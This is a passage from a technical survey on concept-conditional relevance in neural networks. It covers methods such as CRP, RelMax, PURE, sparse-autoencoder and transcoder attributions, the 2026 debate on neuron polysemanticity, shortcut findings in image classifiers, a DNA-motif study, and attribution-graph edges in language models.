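$$\cos_{qp}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\frac{\mathbf{z}^q_m\cdot\mathbf{z}^p_m}{\lVert\mathbf{z}^q_m\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{z}^p_m\rVert},\qquad \rho_{qp}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\cos_{qp}+\cos_{pq}\right).$$

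Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the result lies between zero and one. This measure identified the four button channels, which activate together although the classifier uses them differently. The channel with no relevance for "remote control" is highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard". Similar activation can therefore suggest which channels to examine together, but it doesn't show that they encode one concept.

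### Choosing example images by relevance

The usual way to label a unit is to look at the images that activate it most strongly. Since strong activation doesn't mean that the network uses the unit, Achtibat and colleagues propose Relevance Maximization (RelMax), which picks the images where the unit is most relevant to a prediction. It gives each image $\mathbf{x}$ in a dataset one of two scores:

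$$\mathcal{T}^{\text{rel}}_{\text{sum}}(\mathbf{x})=\sum_i R_i(\mathbf{x}\mid\theta)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathcal{T}^{\text{rel}}_{\text{max}}(\mathbf{x})=\max_i R_i(\mathbf{x}\mid\theta).$$

Here $i$ runs over the positions of the channel, and the condition set $\theta$ specifies the output to explain. The few images with the highest scores become the examples. The sum favours images where the pattern occurs in many places, while the maximum favours images with a single strong occurrence, which may be too small for a viewer to interpret easily. Replacing relevances with activations in either formula gives the usual method.

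While investigating a watermark, Achtibat and colleagues found a group of VGG-16 filters that the two methods labeled differently. The images with the strongest activation had white strokes in common, while those with the highest relevance showed white strokes in written characters. The labels can both be correct, since the filters may respond to any white strokes while the classifier mainly uses them to detect writing. The first label suits a ranking that starts from the filter's own activation, and the second suits one that starts from the output.

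An example image still contains many things besides the concept, so Achtibat and colleagues run CRP on each example and hide the parts that have little relevance for the channel. The parts left visible were all red for one channel behind the "Northern Flicker" prediction and all black or brown eyes for another. A person still chooses the concept's name, but with less guesswork.

RelMax examples also depend on the class in $\theta$. A channel for round shapes might yield wheels for one class and clock faces for another. This can completely hide one of a polysemantic neuron's meanings. If we ran RelMax on the dog-and-maze neuron for dog breeds only, the neuron would probably appear to detect nothing but dogs.

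### Splitting one neuron into several

Conditional scores can help separate a neuron's meanings. Dreyer and colleagues assume that each meaning has its own circuit, here a set of lower-layer neurons that activate the neuron. Two images that activate the neuron for the same reason should then have similar lower-layer scores.

Their method, PURE, takes the 100 images that activate a chosen neuron most strongly. For each image, it scores every neuron one layer down by gradient times activation, with the chosen neuron's activation as the seed. If the lower layer has $n$ neurons, each image becomes a list of $n$ scores.

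PURE then sorts the 100 lists into groups with k-means clustering. This algorithm assigns each list to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Each centre defines a "virtual neuron", and the original network is left unchanged. For a new image, PURE computes the same scores and picks the virtual neuron with the nearest centre. In the made-up example above, dog pictures have scores of (8, 0) and mazes have (0, 8), so two clusters would separate them.

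Dreyer and colleagues tested this on the second-to-last layer of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, three image classifiers trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They needed a measure of whether the images in a cluster look alike, and used CLIP, a model that turns images into vectors so that similar images lie close together. After cropping each image to the part that mattered to the neuron, they computed the distance between the CLIP vectors $\mathbf{e}_i$ and $\mathbf{e}_j$ of every pair,

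$$D_{ij}=\lVert\mathbf{e}_i-\mathbf{e}_j\rVert,$$

and averaged it separately for pairs in the same cluster and pairs in different clusters. A good split has a small average distance within clusters and a large one between them.

To find polysemantic neurons, PURE clustered the CLIP vectors directly and looked for a large gap between the averages of the two clusters. In ResNet-50, it split one neuron's example images into lipstick and boars. Another neuron's two meanings were more closely related, with white spots on dark round objects in one cluster and white spots on birds' wings in the other. Other neurons seemed to have only one meaning, such as lines or the structure of coral.

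An earlier method by O'Mahony and colleagues clusters the images by the activations in the neuron's own layer. On ResNet-101, PURE separated the images better than this method and almost as well as clustering the cropped images with DINOv2, a separate vision model used as an ideal benchmark for visual similarity. The result was the same for three, four or five clusters and for the other two ResNets.

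Activations do worse because they reflect everything in the picture. One neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, and its example images also contained boats or airplanes. Two such images could have very different activations even if the vegetation looked alike, because a lower-layer feature for boats may be strongly active in only one of them. That feature gets no relevance if the neuron doesn't use it. Dreyer and colleagues also found that distances between pairs of images matched the CLIP distances more closely when computed from PURE scores than from activations.

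The main limitation they acknowledge is that they used CLIP and DINOv2 as stand-ins for human judgement, and they suggest controlled tests or human feedback. They have not yet compared other attribution methods, other clustering algorithms, or scores from a whole circuit instead of the layer directly below. PURE is also slightly slower than clustering activations because each image needs a partial backward pass.

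K-means returns as many clusters as the researcher asks for. If asked for two, it will split even a neuron with one meaning, so the split alone is not evidence of polysemanticity. The images in one cluster must also differ meaningfully from those in the other.

### Directions and subspaces

A concept may also correspond to a direction, meaning a weighted sum of the activations in a layer. To condition on a direction, we can give the network new coordinates in which that direction is a single unit. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the layer's activations and $M$ an invertible matrix. We insert two linear layers,

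$$\mathbf{h}=M\mathbf{a},\qquad \mathbf{a}=M^{-1}\mathbf{h}.$$

The second layer undoes the first, so the output doesn't change. Relevance now passes through $\mathbf{h}$ on its way down, and a mask there can keep one direction or several. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) use this construction in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, but require the directions to be at right angles to each other.

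In the worked example, P is 4, Q is 6, and the output is 3P + Q. We can use the sum P + Q and the difference P − Q as new coordinates, with values of 10 and −2. The output equals twice the sum plus the difference, so the sum has a relevance of 20 and the difference has a relevance of −2.

| Lower feature | Relevance through P + Q | Relevance through P − Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 13 |
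| B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| Sum | 20 | −2 | 18 |

The totals are the same as for P and Q, but the new coordinates divide them differently. The totals stay the same for any invertible matrix if the backward pass uses the basic rule in the two inserted layers, because these layers' effects on relevance then cancel. Rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently can change the totals.

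How relevant a direction seems can depend on the other directions in the set. If we keep P + Q but pair it with Q instead of P − Q, the output becomes 3(P + Q) − 2Q, and the relevance of P + Q rises from 20 to 30. A, B and C still supply 50%, 20% and 30% of it, so their ranking stays the same. With directions of length one at right angles to each other, the ambiguity disappears. The relevance of a direction $\mathbf{u}$ under the basic rule is then

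$$R_{\mathbf{u}}=(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{a})(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{g}),$$

where $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations, and no other direction appears in the formula.

Keeping several directions at once means conditioning on a subspace. Chormai and colleagues choose directions by relevance, so that a few account for as much of the prediction as possible. They also divide the directions into several subspaces that capture different parts of the explanation. The optimisation doesn't label these subspaces, so researchers still have to study example images to work out what each one represents.

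### Sparse-autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders offer a much larger choice of concepts, but they reproduce the layer's activations only approximately. If feature $k$ has activation $s_k$ and adds to the reconstruction along the direction $\mathbf{d}_k$, the actual activations are

$$\mathbf{a}=\sum_k s_k\mathbf{d}_k+\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{e},$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant and $\mathbf{e}$ is the reconstruction error. Multiplying both sides by the gradient gives

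$$\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{g}=\sum_k s_k\,(\mathbf{d}_k\cdot\mathbf{g})+\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{g}.$$

The left side is the layer's total relevance under the basic rule. Each term of the sum is the relevance of one feature. The relevance assigned to the constant and the error belongs to no feature.

A small error in the activations can cause a large error in relevance. Suppose an autoencoder for P and Q has one active feature, U, with activation 3 and direction (1, 2), so it reconstructs P and Q as 3 and 6 instead of 4 and 6. The squared length of the error is only 2% of that of the activations. But the error is all in P, which has a weight of 3 for the output, so it accounts for 3 of the 18 points of relevance, or 17%.

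Suppose also that the autoencoder calculates U as 0.3P + 0.3Q. The lower features then score as follows.

| Lower feature | Relevance through U | Relevance through the error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.5 | 5.5 | 13 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 4.5 | −3.5 | 1 |
| Sum | 15 | 3 | 18 |

If we left out the error term, C would rank above B, although B matters more to the output. Replacing the activations with their reconstruction would remove it, but the output would fall from 18 to 15, and we would be explaining a slightly different network.

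The error in U's own layer does not affect a ranking of what U consists of. The autoencoder calculates U from the real values of P and Q, so A, B and C score 1.5, 0.6 and 0.9 with U's activation as the seed. But if the lower-layer features also come from an autoencoder, that autoencoder's error receives a share of U's relevance that might belong to features it failed to learn. Researchers should report that share next to the ranking.

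### Are single neurons cleaner than researchers thought?

Researchers became interested in autoencoders because they believed single neurons were mostly unreadable. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. *NeuronScope* (2026) provides more recent evidence for this view. It uses language-model agents to group what activates a neuron by meaning, and one neuron can have groups as different as causation and the use of prepositions.

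In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued the opposite in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Neurons in many language models can have negative as well as positive activations, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

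Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what the essay calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect related things during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The best-known polysemantic neuron, which responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, may have a single meaning too. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Cammarata now thinks it detects V-shapes, since it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames.

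The 90% figure depends on what counts as a single meaning. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and Cammarata acknowledges that the result changes depending on how one treats such weak activations. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

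The figure also doesn't show how much the interpretation of neurons has improved. Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, but thezvi notes in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures aren't directly comparable. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the 1.7% came from GPT-2 XL, and Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of that model's neurons. This comparison is fairer because it uses the same model, but the tools and criteria have changed.

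In image classifiers, which most CRP studies use, how easily a neuron can be interpreted seems to depend on the architecture. Cammarata reports that almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, were easy to interpret. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with later architectural improvements, 99–100% were. Yet the lipstick-and-boar images come from a neuron in a ResNet, which is newer than InceptionV1. The images may share a visual pattern that nobody has noticed, but until someone finds it, a researcher who masks that neuron should treat its meanings separately.

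In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap focus on what a neuron contributes rather than what activates it. They find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John".

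This neuron shows why the two sides can disagree about the same evidence. Its output has one clear meaning, but different lower-layer features presumably activate it in the two cases. PURE might well split it into a password neuron and a Bible neuron. A conditional ranking orders the features in the layers below the concept, so a neuron with a single output meaning can still need several rankings, one for each kind of input.

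In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trace which lower neurons activate each neuron and which higher neurons it affects. They then cluster these connections into "modes", much as PURE clusters lower-layer scores. In the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one with much larger effects than the others. They agree that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

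Readable neurons would be less useful if a model needed very many of them at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, which makes neuron-level circuits practical. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in their model's specialised sub-networks to zero, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

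In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Tigges and colleagues' model, from Goodfire, is also a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and this routing may account for some of the apparent cleanness. In two other models of this type, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, though inneratom-ai hasn't yet run that check on the Goodfire model.

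These counts limit what a short ranking can explain, though they don't test what the neurons mean. A list of the ten most relevant neurons may leave out many that matter, even if every name on it is right. Nanda raises a related worry that a neuron for pointed objects could mean something quite different when another neuron is also active. In Shone and Dunlap's practical tests in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

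## What have conditional rankings shown in image and sequence models?

Researchers have mostly used CRP to rank a network's channels by their relevance to an output. Fewer studies rank lower-layer channels by their relevance to a hidden concept, so there is much less evidence about what a concept consists of than about which concepts matter to a prediction.

### Breaking a concept into its parts

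In the bee-eater example, Achtibat and colleagues followed the "animal on branch" channel of VGG-16 down through the next two convolutional layers, keeping the two most relevant channels at each step. Some of these lower channels correspond to the branch ("wood (horizontal)" and "brown, knobby") and others to the plumage ("colorful feathers" and "colorful threads"). For this photograph, the channel seems to have combined something colourful and feathery with something horizontal. If so, a bright woollen scarf on a wooden rail might activate it too. Such a graph is useful partly because it suggests predictions like this, which a researcher could check with new pictures.

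A second graph shows a channel for lizards' legs and heads, applied to a photograph of a green anole (a small lizard). The lower channels respond to heads, eyes, scales, legs, and thin or thick tube-like shapes. Heatmaps for the separate routes highlight either the lizard's head or its legs, so the channel can become active in more than one way.

The third graph shows which lower channels matter to a channel that the researchers named "animal in dry grassland" when the picture is of a leopard. The most important ones respond to leaves, grass and straw, and a channel for dots receives a smaller part of the relevance. On this picture, the channel depends mostly on the vegetation, although its name suggests that it detects an animal.

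These three pictures were hand-picked, and each graph shows only two or three of the hundreds of channels in a layer. In other examples, the researchers couldn't find convincing names for the channels. On a photograph of a koala, four of the five most relevant channels highlighted the face, but the example images didn't make clear what they detected there. The graphs also stop two layers below the concept, so the convergence that Sixt and colleagues found has had few layers in which to build up.

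### A watermark that several classes share

Image classifiers sometimes learn shortcuts, which are features that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data. Achtibat and colleagues found one in a version of VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. The heatmap for a photograph of a safe highlighted a band across the middle, where the picture had a watermark. The researchers added up each filter's relevance inside that band to find the filters that responded to the watermark.

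They then set the 20 most relevant of these filters to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in the four most likely classes. The filters had helped the prediction, but the network could still recognise the safe without them, so it must also have used other features.

The researchers then searched in reverse, starting with one of the filters, number 361, and looking for the classes in which it was most relevant. These included whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers, and many of the pictures had similar watermarks. Some watermarks were so faint that a person could easily miss them, but heatmaps restricted to filter 361 highlighted the letters. Checking only the "safe" class would not have revealed how widespread the problem was.

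Filter 361 also has legitimate uses, helping the network recognise a puma by its whiskers and a spider's web by its threads. Deleting the filter could make the network worse at recognising these classes, so Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting its effect only in the classes where it acts as a shortcut.

Other shortcuts had a larger effect on the prediction. VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a man standing in water "swimming trunks", but the five most relevant channels responded to his upper body, skin and hair and to the water, and none responded to the trunks. When the researchers zeroed filters for bare skin, confidence in "swimming trunks" fell quickly.

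A network that classifies skin lesions had learned to use the colourful plasters in some of its training pictures. Achtibat and colleagues copied the activations at the position of a plaster into 160 pictures without one. On average, the score for ordinary moles rose, and in some cases the predicted class changed. This is worrying because a plaster doesn't indicate whether a lesion is dangerous. The researchers copied the activations of all channels at that position, so the experiment confirms that plasters affect the classification but doesn't test the top-ranked channel separately.

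On one of these pictures, the most relevant channel in a late layer responded to plasters and the most relevant one in the first layer responded to yellow. Both rankings are for the output, so they don't show whether the network recognises plasters by their colour. The yellow channel could have affected the output without going through the plaster channel. Ranking the first-layer channels by their relevance to the plaster channel would show how much of that channel's relevance comes from yellow.

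### Similar channels with opposite effects

The four button channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 are active on the same pictures, but the round-button and keyboard channels have opposite effects on "remote control" and "laptop". Merging the channels to simplify the network could remove a difference that it uses to tell the two classes apart.

Similarity can also be misleading when it forms a chain, because each filter can resemble the next while the first and last have little in common. In the same layer, Achtibat and colleagues started from a filter for the faces and fur of cats and moved step by step through similar filters, including ones for flat-nosed pets with big eyes and for dark dots on round shapes. They ended at a filter for objects of nearly uniform colour.

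The button example is based on relevance scores for a few pictures. A direct test would be to zero the keyboard filter on a photograph of a remote control. If the filter's negative relevance is correct, the score for "remote control" should rise.

### Can people use these explanations?

In September 2022, Achtibat and colleagues tested CRP with 125 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who had to judge whether a black border around a picture had influenced a classifier's prediction.

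They trained two versions of VGG-16. For the first, they put the border only on training pictures from 30 classes, so the network learned to use it as a clue. For the second, they put it on every picture, which made it useless as a clue. When they cropped the border out of the test pictures, the output score fell by 31.2% on average in the first network and by 0.3% in the second.

The researchers divided the workers into five groups of 25 and gave each group explanations from a different method. The methods were CRP, LRP, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from a late layer, and SHAP, which here estimated the importance of image regions by hiding them in many combinations. Every worker judged 14 pictures, seven from each network.

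With CRP, workers detected 89.1% of the true influences and correctly rejected 72.6% of the non-influences. The figures were 74.9% and 52.6% for Grad-CAM, and 53.7% and 49.7% for integrated gradients, which is close to guessing. The next table gives the overall accuracy and the workers' ratings of their own confidence and the clarity of the explanations.

| Method | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
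|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

Participants' impressions were a poor guide to their accuracy. The integrated-gradients group was the most confident and the least accurate. CRP got the lowest clarity rating, though it nearly tied with Grad-CAM. Achtibat and colleagues think the amount of information may have overwhelmed some participants. Even with CRP, participants judged that the border mattered in about 27% of the cases where it had almost no effect.

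The advantage in accuracy is large, but it's hard to tell what caused it. Workers in the other groups saw one heatmap per picture. The CRP group saw the four most relevant channels of one layer, each with its own heatmap, a cut-out of the relevant part of the picture, example images and a suggested name. An automatic tool wrote the names, and the researchers, who knew about the border, revised them where they thought necessary. A name that mentioned a black edge would have nearly revealed the answer.

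The comparison with LRP shows the problem most clearly, because CRP uses the same kind of backward pass. The 24-percentage-point gap between the two methods could come from separating relevance by channel, from the example images, or from the names. Showing another group the same display with channels ranked by activation would help distinguish these causes.

The workers also knew what flaw to look for, whereas engineers usually have to find unexpected ones, which is harder. The workers weren't specialists, and Achtibat and colleagues say future studies should examine the effects of training and prior knowledge. They chose groups of 25 so that the differences in accuracy would be statistically significant. If they settled on this number after seeing some of the results, the significance tests are less reliable than they appear.

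*LLEXICORP* (2025) adds a step that interprets CRP's output to make it clearer to end users. The step starts from the channels most relevant to a prediction, with their scores, heatmaps and example images. This could make CRP easier to read, but it would also make it easier to accept a wrong name for a channel.

### Objects that depend on their surroundings

Heatmaps are especially uninformative for networks that locate objects, because the highlighted area often resembles the object the network has already outlined. Dreyer and colleagues used their version of CRP to study how much these networks rely on an object's surroundings. In one picture, a channel for vertical bars helped the network detect a horse because of the hurdle beside it.

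To measure this, they gave each channel a context score, which is the fraction of its positive relevance that falls outside the object. They calculated the scores separately for each class, since one channel can have several uses. For example, a channel for wavy textures responded to blankets on beds, feathers on birds and water around boats.

They then altered the backgrounds with noise or plain colours and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. In four networks, this change correlated with the context score at 0.55 to 0.80. Context scores based on activation did almost as well by this measure, at 0.50 to 0.71, but they greatly overestimated the role of the background, with a typical error of 0.40 compared with 0.17 for CRP. The reason can be seen in a channel for giraffe skin, which was active on every giraffe in the picture, while its relevance was concentrated on the one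 the researchers wanted to explain.

This test isn't fully independent, because it compares one quantity based on relevance with another. Changing the network's input or activations and observing the output gives more convincing evidence. Dreyer and colleagues noticed that channels for dogs were relevant when the object detector YOLOv6 found a frisbee. When they edited the dog out of a picture, the network no longer detected the frisbee. When they left the dog in and zeroed the dog channels instead, the frisbee's score fell by about 6% on average. Zeroing those channels caused no significant change in pictures without dogs.

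The bias is therefore real but usually modest. A 6% drop would make the network miss a frisbee only if it was already unsure. Editing out the dog may also have had effects that the chosen channels don't account for.

Similarly, zeroing the channels for people affected surfboard detections more than zeroing the surfboard channels affected detections of people. In some pictures, removing only three background channels made the network miss the surfboard. The likely reason is that 97% of surfboards in the training data appeared with a person, but only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard.

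### From filters to DNA patterns

*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing*, an October 2026 study of zebrafish embryos, used CRP to choose which parts of the network to examine, then compared what those parts detect with known biology. It took this approach because a heatmap of DNA letters means little by itself, unlike a heatmap of a dog, in which a person can recognise an ear.

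The researchers treated each convolutional filter as one unit, for a total of 352 units in five layers. A unit's score for a cell type is its relevance to the network's predicted accessibility in that cell type, summed over the DNA sequence. To see which letters a unit responded to, they restricted the backward pass to that unit and continued it to the DNA sequence. They used the basic rule in every layer except the first, so both positive and negative contributions counted.

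The researchers used a simulation to show why they wanted something stricter than ranking the units by these scores. They built a network with 32 filters, each detecting one made-up DNA pattern. The network uses 16 of them. Eight detect patterns that really affect the outcome, and the other eight are shortcuts. Picking the eight filters with the highest average relevance found only about half of the real ones, even with more data. In one run, five of the eight were shortcuts.

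The relevance scores were accurate, because the simulated network does use its shortcuts. Relevance measures what a network uses, which may differ from what matters in the world. Biologists who want to learn about embryos from a network need to know both.

The study addresses this with a statistical test that also takes the measured accessibility into account. The test arranges a layer's units in a tree, with similarly scored units close together, and works down from the whole layer to smaller groups. At each group, it checks whether the units' relevance helps to predict how the cell types differ, given the relevance of all the other units in the layer. If it does, the test moves on to the smaller groups within that group; otherwise, it stops there. In the simulation, this kept the risk of any false selection near the intended 5%.

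The test can still pick a shortcut. This happened in the simulation when a shortcut's pattern tended to occur with a real pattern that the network ignored. The shortcut then carried information about the outcome, though it wasn't the cause.

In the zebrafish network, the test selected 112 of the 352 units. Most of those in the first layer were specific to a single cell type, while units in the second to fourth layers were often relevant to several related types, such as different nerve cells. The researchers then looked for known motifs, which are short DNA patterns where regulatory proteins attach. For each selected unit and cell type, they took the 500 sequences with the highest relevance, extracted recurring patterns from the unit's maps, and compared them with a database of 1,019 motifs.

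Many of the matches make biological sense. First-layer units for the endoderm, the neural crest and the epidermis matched the motifs of GATA2, TFAP2E and TP73, proteins with known roles in those tissues. Motifs of the SOX family were common in nerve cells. The network received no information about motifs during training, so the researchers regard this agreement as an independent check.

This evidence is encouraging but has two weaknesses. The matching software reports the closest motif it finds, so a match alone is weak evidence. The sequences for each cell type were also among those most specific to it, so they probably contain many of its motifs regardless of which unit is examined. The statistical guarantee covers the selection of units but not their interpretation.

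The maps also connect a unit directly to the DNA letters, so for a unit in the fourth layer, they show which letters mattered but not which first-layer units detected them. Identifying those units would require the kind of graph that Achtibat and colleagues drew for the bee-eater.

### Other ways to link concepts across layers

Recent work on image networks has returned to how lower-layer concepts form higher ones, often representing concepts as learned directions instead of single channels. Some of this work relies on correlations instead of measuring contributions. *ConceptFlow* (2025) links two concepts if the network's attention to them rises and falls together across many images, because a higher concept should appear when the lower concepts it depends on are present. But concepts can also appear together because the things they represent do. Grass and cows often appear in the same picture,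 so a grass concept could seem to contribute to a cow concept that doesn't use it.

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) change the network itself so that concept contributions add up exactly to the output. They replace ordinary layers with B-cos layers, which have no biases and multiply each input by a weight that depends on how well the whole input matches the unit's weights. They also place sparse autoencoders inside the network and pass only the reconstruction to later layers. This removes the error term that complicates conditional scores when an autoencoder only approximates a layer. In a picture of a school bus, an early-layer concept for yellow contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus". The same calculation can divide the activation of a late-layer concept, such as "wheel", among early-layer concepts.

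Even when concepts' contributions add up exactly to the output, they don't predict exactly how the output changes when a concept is removed. Suppose a B-cos unit has weights 0.6 and 0.8 and inputs 3 and 4. The inputs align perfectly with the weights, so the unit outputs 5, with 1.8 from the first input and 3.2 from the second. Setting the first input to zero also makes the alignment worse, so the output falls to 2.56. The drop is 2.44, although the first input contributed only 1.8. FaCT also explains a specially built network, so it can't show how an existing one works.

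*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) scores how much a concept in one layer contributes to a chosen concept in a later layer. Its method, ICAT, approximates the earlier layer's activations as a combination of learned concept directions. It passes this approximation through the layers in between and measures how well the result aligns with the chosen concept, giving more weight to positions where that concept is strongly active. An attribution method then divides the alignment among the earlier layer's concepts. Repeating this for many pairs produces a graph of the whole network.

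The study tests a ranking by deleting or inserting the lower-layer concepts in order of importance and tracking how closely the later layer aligns with the chosen concept. Most tests of CRP instead measure changes in the network's final output. They would miss a lower-layer feature that is essential to a concept when the concept itself has little effect on the output.

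## How are components ranked in language models?

Researchers who study language models measure how much one hidden feature contributes to another far more often than those who study image classifiers, though they rarely call it conditional relevance. They usually draw the scores as edges in an attribution graph, which shows how features activate each other as the model predicts the next word for a single prompt. Each edge is the score that the basic LRP rule would give the lower feature if the backward pass started at the higher one.

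### The residual stream and transcoders

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token, and each layer adds to this list instead of replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream. If $\mathbf{r}^{(l)}$ is the total for one token after layer $l$, then

$$\mathbf{r}^{(l)}=\mathbf{r}^{(l-1)}+\mathbf{a}^{(l)}+\mathbf{m}^{(l)},$$

where $\mathbf{a}^{(l)}$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $\mathbf{m}^{(l)}$ is the output of its feed-forward block, or MLP. Only attention moves information from one token to another.

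Since later layers keep what earlier ones added, a feature in layer 2 can contribute directly to a feature in layer 20. A ranking of a concept's components can therefore include features from every earlier layer.

MLP blocks complicate this because their units are nonlinear, so the effect of one feature on another across a block changes with the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates some feature after the block. A test on one prompt can show this, but not whether a feature for English surnames would also activate the later feature.

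A transcoder avoids this problem. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reproducing a set of activations. The transcoder's features can then replace the MLP's own units, and fixed weights connect them to features elsewhere in the model.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders. Each feature in these transcoders takes its input at one layer and adds to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When it replaced all the MLPs, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts.

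To explain a given prompt, they therefore correct the substitute by adding the transcoder's errors back as constants and holding the attention weights and normalisation factors at their original values. The result, which they call a local replacement model, has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original on that prompt, but it may still respond differently if a researcher changes something.

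### An edge is a conditional score

The only nonlinear steps left in the local replacement model are the features' own activation functions. Let source feature $s$ have activation $a_s$ and add $a_s\mathbf{d}_s$ to the residual stream. Target feature $t$ has a direction $\mathbf{e}_t$, and its pre-activation $h_t$ is the dot product of that direction with whatever arrives at its layer and token. With attention and normalisation held constant, a matrix $J_{st}$ describes how an addition travels from the source to the target. Linearity then allows us to split the pre-activation by source:

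$$h_t=\mathbf{e}_t\cdot\sum_s J_{st}\,(a_s\mathbf{d}_s)=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad w_{s\to t}=\mathbf{e}_t\cdot J_{st}\mathbf{d}_s.$$

Each term of the sum is an edge, $A_{s\to t}=a_s w_{s\to t}$. If the source adds to several layers below the target, the weight includes its contributions to all of them. The sources also include the embeddings of the prompt's tokens and the transcoder's errors.

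The edge weight $A_{s\to t}$ is the contribution $z_{ij}=a_iw_{ij}$ from the basic LRP rule. If an LRP pass starts at $t$ with $h_t$ as the seed, the source receives the fraction $A_{s\to t}/h_t$ of that seed, which equals $A_{s\to t}$. The edge weight is therefore the source's conditional relevance for the target, limited to its direct contribution. Contributions that pass through another feature are counted in that feature's edges.

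This example uses made-up numbers for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The target is a "Texas" feature on the last token with direction (2, 1), and the normalisation factor is ½. A "state" feature on the same token has activation 3 and adds along (1, −1), so its weight is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A "Dallas" feature on an earlier token has activation 4 and adds along (1, 1). An attention head copies half of this vector to the last token, so the feature's weight is 0.5 × (2 + 1)/2 = 0.75. A "country" feature has activation 1 and adds along (−1, 0), so its weight is −1. The errors contribute 0.5.

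| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge to "Texas" | Share | Share of absolute total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 75% | 50% |
| "state" | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 37.5% | 25% |
| Errors | | | 0.5 | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| "country" | 1 | −1 | −1 | −25% | 16.7% |
| Sum | | | 4 | 100% | 100% |

The edges add up to 4, the pre-activation of "Texas". The transcoder's activation function leaves pre-activations above a threshold unchanged, so the activation of "Texas" is also 4.

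The 0.75 depends on how strongly the head attended to "Dallas", which the edge doesn't explain. Sometimes the missing explanation is the most interesting step. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active on the tokens after "(B)", but it didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

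### From edges to a ranking

Even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To find the nodes that matter, Ameisen and colleagues score each one's influence on the output over every route, direct or indirect. They first take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for its target:

$$N_{ts}=\frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_k |A_{k\to t}|}.$$

The strength of a route is the product of these numbers along it. Multiplying the matrix $N$ by itself adds up all the two-step routes between each pair of nodes, $N^3$ adds up the three-step routes, and so on. The total influence is

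$$B=N+N^2+N^3+\cdots=(I-N)^{-1}-I.$$

The second form holds because multiplying $I+N+N^2+\cdots$ by $I-N$ cancels everything except $I$. Edges only run forward, so every route is finite and the series ends.

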